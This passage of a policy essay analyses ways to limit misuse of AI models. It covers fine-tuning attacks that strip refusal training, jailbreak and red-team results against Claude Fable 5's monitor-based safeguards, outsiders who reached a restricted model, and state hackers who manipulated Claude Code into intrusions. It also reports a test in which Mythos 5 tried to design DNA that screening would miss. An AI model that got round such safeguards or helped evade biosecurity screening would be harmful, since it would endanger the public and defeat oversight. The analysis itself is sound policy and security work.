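The other approach is to leave the knowledge in, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and make the refusals hard to undo. Henderson and colleagues proposed something similar in 2022, and researchers have since published dozens of methods. So far none has worked well enough to rely on, so people who hold a model's weights can still remove the safeguards its developer trained into it.

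*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, making 40 attempts at each kind with different settings. It looked for attacks that made a model comply with harmful requests without lowering its score on a general test by more than a tenth, because a compliant model that no longer works well is of little use.

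Every model, including all five with added defences, failed against at least one kind of attack. The testers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they met the harmful request, and each model's highest score was above 0.74. The score doesn't measure whether the advice would work in a laboratory, so a filtered model could in principle score high without having the knowledge to give correct advice.

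Hossain and colleagues also write that, in earlier research, the inventors of a defence often reported that it survived thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other people tested such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* tested its own filter, so its results call for some caution, although it attacked the filter harder than most inventors do.

A criminal can realistically make the 360 attempts with an open-weight model, because they can run it unmonitored on a private machine, where 359 failures would use up only time and electricity.

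### Mythos Preview and the problem of who gets in

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) favours restricting specific dangerous capabilities over restricting whole models, perhaps by publishing most of a model and requiring identity checks for the parts most useful to hackers. Nobody has shown how to separate those parts, and De Gregorio concedes that separating them would be technically difficult.

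Anthropic took a simpler approach and kept all the weights. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to the Linux Foundation, large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

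The restriction failed on the first day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group that met in a private chat channel guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group made its guess using information hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

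The first outsiders to get in were apparently not sophisticated threat actors, and they did not steal the weights. They could only use the model on its owner's computers, and the owner could cut off their access once it found out, whereas the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan gave everyone a copy they could keep.

Wider access makes such leaks more likely, so vetting works best while few people need the model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need tools this powerful to defend themselves. If each organisation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), 200 organisations would have about a 1 in 50 chance of a leak, and 200,000 would produce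 about 20 leaks.

### Fable 5: one model with two sets of rules

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a more powerful model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but runs with extra safeguards, went to the public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards against hacking. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked in most of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Similar safeguards cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model.

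Another safeguard is a technical block on using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited this, but Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to enforce this kind of term. Anthropic says it added the block to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The block applies whether or not a court would uphold the term.

Before the launch, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to complete simple hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. People did less well in a public competition, where contestants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards. They got past the safeguards on two of the simpler tasks and found no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks most or all forbidden hacking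 tasks. However, the contestants couldn't fully automate their attempts or return to an earlier point after being blocked, and a real attacker might be able to do both.

Professional testers got further. Within a few hours, Britain's AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but it could not reliably get a whole attack. One firm spent five days adapting a technique that made a similarly protected Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic expected its safeguards to last several days against the best experts. It wants any remaining way around them to be slow and costly enough for the company to notice before anyone uses that method at scale.

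A few days can be enough for a company to respond to an attack if it monitors its model, because every blocked attempt leaves a record and Anthropic can change the safeguards overnight. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Even so, it thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

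Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to shut off both models. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

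Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. If so, this lapse added almost no risk. A new safeguard blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

These measures also burden honest users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, including those from researchers looking for medicines. Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions overall, but a virologist would have met them constantly. Keeping records for 30 days is also a problem for businesses with confidential data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company introduced a system meant to protect business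 data as well as keeping no records would, while still letting the company look for misuse.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and those who pass vetting face fewer blocks. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a similar arrangement for filtered models, in which the developer would keep the removed knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models could access.

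### Spies with accounts

Anthropic's usual safeguards did not stop a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, from using its models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected this activity in mid-September 2025. The hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic identified the group with "high confidence". The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic then banned the accounts and added defences to flag similar attacks.

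The ban didn't recover anything the group had taken, and the hackers still had their skills and worked for the same employer. But Anthropic learned of the operation from activity on its own service, identified who was responsible and cut off their access, whereas Meta couldn't see how ChatBIT was being used.

*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar case a year later, in which a group aligned with Russia's foreign intelligence service used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The hackers also broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to computers they controlled. Anthropic disrupted this operation too.

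Both groups used a closed American model, run by a company that could monitor them, although they could have downloaded an open-weight one. They may have accepted the risk of a ban because the closed model was better. A ban does little harm to a state, whose hackers face no prosecution at home and can open new accounts under other names.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. None of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is consistent with the new safeguards working, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of that period, and the report includes only a selection of the most notable cases. Martin observes that Anthropic didn't publish figures on how much misuse it detects overall.

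People can also get around a ban by opening many fake accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, and said they came through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. On the busiest day there were nearly 3 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 900 per account, which might not look odd for a business customer. Closing one account would have removed less than a thousandth of the operation's capacity.

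Bans matter more to someone with little to gain. The small fraud business in the deterrence example stood to make $50,000. If each ban cost it $1,000 in new identities, payment cards and lost time, it would give up once it expected 50 bans, while the ransomware gang could put up with 4,100.

Account records can also make the criminal law more effective, which a licence can't do. The fraud business faced a 10 per cent chance of a $2 million penalty. If an AI company passed records to the police and this raised the chance to 12.5 per cent, the expected profit would disappear. For the gang's expected profit to disappear, the chance would have to rise from 2 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

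### DNA orders and rented computers

Fraudsters and people planning biological weapons can both avoid account records by downloading a model. But a biological weapon also requires physical materials, and some suppliers can refuse to sell them.

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. Before filling an order, a supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. Many of the larger suppliers do this voluntarily. The supplier doesn't need to know where the customer got help, so the checks work whether it came from a closed model such as Claude, an open-weight model such as DeepSeek, or a textbook.

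A customer can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, or try to disguise the sequence. AI might help with the disguise. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to design DNA fragments that screening would miss. DNA screening also doesn't protect against chemical weapons. In Anthropic's chemical tests, participants using the model produced plans that relied partly on unregulated materials, which a supplier would have no obvious reason to refuse to sell. The plans were plausible on paper but untested, and the model couldn't solve the problems of producing the weapon in quantity.

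Cloud providers, which rent out computers, can similarly limit who uses open-weight models as large as Kimi K3, because few criminals could run such models on their own machines. A provider that checks identities can turn away sanctioned organisations and later identify customers to the police. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

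A provider can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it often can't tell whether the customer's model is writing ransomware. It can therefore help mainly by verifying customers' names, which are easy to fake or borrow. Anthropic's trouble with customers' nationality in June shows that even a leading AI company may know little about its customers. A gang can also rent computing through a front company or from a foreign provider that doesn't check its customers, or run a smaller model on its own computers.

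The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure affects three kinds of actor, assuming they can't find a comparable model that lacks the measure.

| Measure | Amateur | Ransomware gang | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Denies specialised knowledge, unless the amateur finds the missing documents | Little effect, since hacking draws on general programming skill | Little effect, since it can hire experts |
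| Tamper-resistant training | May deny for a while | Little effect so far | Little effect so far |
| Access for vetted organisations only | Mostly denies | Denies, unless an insider at a partner helps | Makes access harder, but bribery and theft remain |
| Blocking requests on a hosted model | Denies most dangerous help | Denies some help and delays the rest | Delays |
| Monitoring and bans | Disrupts, and may deter | Disrupts until it opens new accounts | Disrupts, possibly after some attacks have succeeded |
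| Screening DNA orders | Denies, at suppliers that screen | Not relevant to its business | Little effect if it has its own laboratories |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | May deter | Deters some, but front companies get through | Little effect |

Most of these measures block or disrupt misuse, and few deter anyone. They work best against amateurs, whom critics of licences seldom mention. They do more against the gang than a licence does, especially when the gang wants a model that only one company has. The strongest results so far against the intelligence service are bans that came after some of the damage. None of these measures would do much to stop the fraud business, which needs only a small downloaded model.

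## Foreign, stolen and already released models

The fraud business can download its small model from a developer in any country, but a law on weights binds only the developers a government can reach. This is a problem for premise 5, that regulation should address weights because licences bind only people willing to obey them. If California fined Moonshot for publishing a model in Beijing, the state would have trouble collecting, and a fraudster in Los Angeles could download the model the same day.

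### Substitution and marginal risk

*Substitution* means switching to another model or tool when a rule restricts the first choice. Suppose a rule takes away a model that 1,000 fraudsters use. If 900 of them switch to an equally good model, 60 switch to one that is half as useful and 40 give up, the rule prevents only 7 per cent of the fraud. (The numbers are invented.)

The marginal risk by which NTIA wanted to judge open-weight models can be written as a subtraction:

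marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The risk added by releasing a model is the harm people would do with it minus the harm they would do without it, using other models, search engines and textbooks. The more easily people can substitute these for the model, the less any one release matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by this difference in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that most research on misuse hadn't established what the models added.

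Marginal risk is a good way to judge a single release but can mislead a legislature considering all of them. If two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk because the other is available, even though the two together may add a great deal. Similarly, if each of twenty releases raises the expected harm by 2 per cent over the one before, none looks alarming, but the total rises by 49 per cent.

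### The arithmetic of delay

A hostile user who wants a particular ability can start work as soon as one adequate source has it. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the dates when each source first offers a good enough model, the starting date is

*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Restricting one source of models delays a user only if that source would have been the first to provide an adequate model, and the delay lasts only until another source provides one. Models that can write adequate scam letters are already available, so no rule on future releases would delay someone who wants to write them.

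For more demanding work, the dates depend on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

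Those counts grow every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The lag on the day of release, 64 days for Kimi and 175 for Ergo, is closer to how long a hostile user had to wait. Kimi scored higher, so the two figures refer to different levels of ability, and following a single level is clearer.

Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score when its weights came out on 4 November, and Ergo reached it on 1 December. The table assumes that no other open-weight model reached the score before Ergo, and that safeguards prevented the user from using Fable 5.

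| Whose releases a rule blocks | First open-weight source at Fable 5's level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | None |
| American developers' | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | None |
| Chinese developers' | Ergo, 1 December | 27 days |
| Both countries' | A later model from elsewhere, or a leak | Unknown |

An American rule would therefore have achieved nothing here, even if every American developer had obeyed it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a similar point in June about Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Uren took a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that governments no longer expect to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious actors.

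But the table is based on the assumption that the leading American companies keep their best weights private. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, hostile users would have had them 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. An American rule against publishing the most capable models would guard against such a decision, which no federal statute now prevents.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

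At hacking, open-weight models may lag the best closed models by more than three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October that the open-weight model best at hacking was as capable as the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, which puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

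Epoch AI's estimate differs from Raschka's partly because Epoch AI measured back from October, although Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 in August and planned to release the weights at the end of that month. Counting back to April from August, as Raschka would, gives a lag of between four and five months. Raschka also used a general index and a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after Epoch AI had published its estimate. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

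Other estimates suggest that the lag in hacking isn't much longer than the general one. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average general lag of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

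*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten when they were private. This may be because developers can train their models on public questions. Hackers attack systems that no benchmark covers, so the longer lag may be a better guide to how useful open-weight models are to them.

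All these comparisons start from the public release of a closed model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that American companies tend to hold models back for months before release, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The closed developers' lead is therefore longer than these comparisons suggest, and they could use the months before release to find and fix flaws.

A model that is months behind can still be the better choice for a criminal with a small budget. On one of AISI's simulated network attacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 but got less far.

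### Keeping weights from thieves

A rule against publishing weights achieves little if someone steals them, and an insider can leak them even when the developer follows the rule. LLaMA leaked without anyone breaking into Meta. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately.

Stopping a state from stealing a model's weights is much harder than stopping an amateur. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the highest level and that getting there would require help from national security agencies. Its recommendations include keeping very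 few copies of the weights, limiting which employees can access them, and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs.

Large model files are harder to steal over a network because they take longer to copy. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a file the size of Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes, in about three and a half hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 18 days, which gives security staff more time to notice. Text answers to customers are small enough to fit under such a limit. But the limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

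An intelligence service that has stolen a model's weights has good reason to keep them secret, both to protect its source and to deny them to rivals. A ransomware gang would therefore probably still have to wait for an open-weight model. A rule on releasing weights, combined with ordinary security, could delay the gang for months, even if it didn't delay the intelligence service at all.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the file, by training on its answers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. If the copying accounts for much of those developers' progress, blocking it would delay open-weight models, which a ban on American releases can't do. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the copying contributes.

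### What is already public

A new law restricting the release of models would not remove the copies people already have. If the United States and China both banned the release of powerful models tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on thousands of computers.

People can also make an old model more useful after its release by fine-tuning it or writing better software around it. Capable models also become easier to run. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier. If cloud providers checked the identities of people using very large models, the checks might therefore restrict access to a given ability for only about a year.

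A ban could still limit future increases in risk. Its value would depend on how much the models it stopped would have added to existing risk. That could be a lot if the next generation could do something dangerous that Kimi K3.1 Pro can't.

### The House report on Chinese models

US policymakers' main concern about foreign open-weight models has been American companies' reliance on them. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace.

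Bot Mutiny relates some of what the committees found:

- Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
- Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool Cursor on one from Moonshot, which became public only after an outside developer identified it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and said that replacing one could take up to six months.

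The report contains 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want a list of the models inside each product, so that buyers know what they are running.

These proposals address real worries, such as hidden flaws in a model or a developer that suddenly raises its prices. But they mostly bind American businesses and agencies, which already obey the law. A ban on DeepSeek in federal contracts wouldn't affect someone like the attacker the chairmen themselves mention, who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

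A proposed government programme to produce an American open-weight model could help hostile users. If the model were better than any Chinese one, they would get its capabilities sooner than they could from any other source. The programme might still be worthwhile, since companies, hospitals and researchers would have the model too, but it would conflict with the aim of delaying attackers.

Two other groups of recommendations are more relevant to hostile users. One would have companies and agencies share information about threats and strengthen their defences, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses. The other would penalise developers that copy American models, which might lengthen the lag.

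### What defenders can do with the time

A delay is useful if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get a model that exploits them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction worked, but 10,000 is a lot even if many of the flaws were minor. It is also a fair answer to Uren, because the head start debated in June still had two months left.

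Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Open-source developers often publish a repair in their code before users receive it as an update, and an attacker can study the change to identify the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this with the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. So defenders who publish thousands of repairs also help attackers find those flaws, unless they deliver updates much faster.

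In October 2026 so many critical software flaws became public that people called it "Black October". The emergency teams that respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes this strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. The strain could equally mean that five months was too short.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. If defenders repaired 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month (an invented rate), they would fix 8 per cent in two weeks and 56 per cent in five months. Delay helps less where nothing can be repaired. Pensioners won't become much better at spotting scam letters in five months, and a new vaccine could take far longer.

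### Few developers, many users

Defenders of release rules also point out that developers are much easier to find than users. Few companies can train a model like GLM-5.3, and they announce it when they do. Nobody has a list of the people behind the millions of downloads of DeepSeek V4-Flash.

Zhipu's behaviour gives this reply some support. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. No American law required this. Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch quotes an observer who thought the delay showed that Chinese management of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated".

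But the safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Bot Mutiny reports that further tampering, estimated to cost $4,400, cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

American pressure on Zhipu has limits as well. The company was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell it, but it built the model anyway. Congress could order Hugging Face to remove Chinese weights, but users could still download them from ModelScope, a Chinese repository run by Alibaba.

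Even if only a few developers can build a dangerous model, hostile users need just one of them to release it. Suppose ten developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of withholding such a model. The chance that all ten withhold it is only 35 per cent. If common rules raised each developer's chance to 99 per cent, the combined chance would be 90 per cent. A release rule therefore works only if nearly every developer complies, whereas banning one user's account does some good by itself.

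### Agreements between states

Common rules would require the United States and China to agree, since each can regulate developers that the other can't. No treaty commits them to limits on publishing weights. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but accepted no obligations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, doesn't include China and exempts software in the public domain. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is meant to be binding, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy, and China hasn't signed it.

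At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The promise is voluntary and each company sets its own limits, so Zhipu could publish GLM-5.3 without clearly breaking it.

China has reasons for and against a stricter agreement. Criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese banks as easily as against Korean ones, and the House chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. But they also quote the State Council's aim of building an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is hard to do without publishing good models. The American government would also have to drop its policy of encouraging open-weight releases before asking China to change.

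Checking compliance would be easier than with most weapons agreements, because a government can't secretly publish a model to the whole world the way it can hide a missile or a laboratory. The other side would know of a breach within hours, though by then it would be too late to recall the weights. Negotiators would have to agree in advance how to test whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and who may see the results. Even with an agreement in place, a developer in a third country could still publish such a model, but hostile users would have to wait until that developer caught up.
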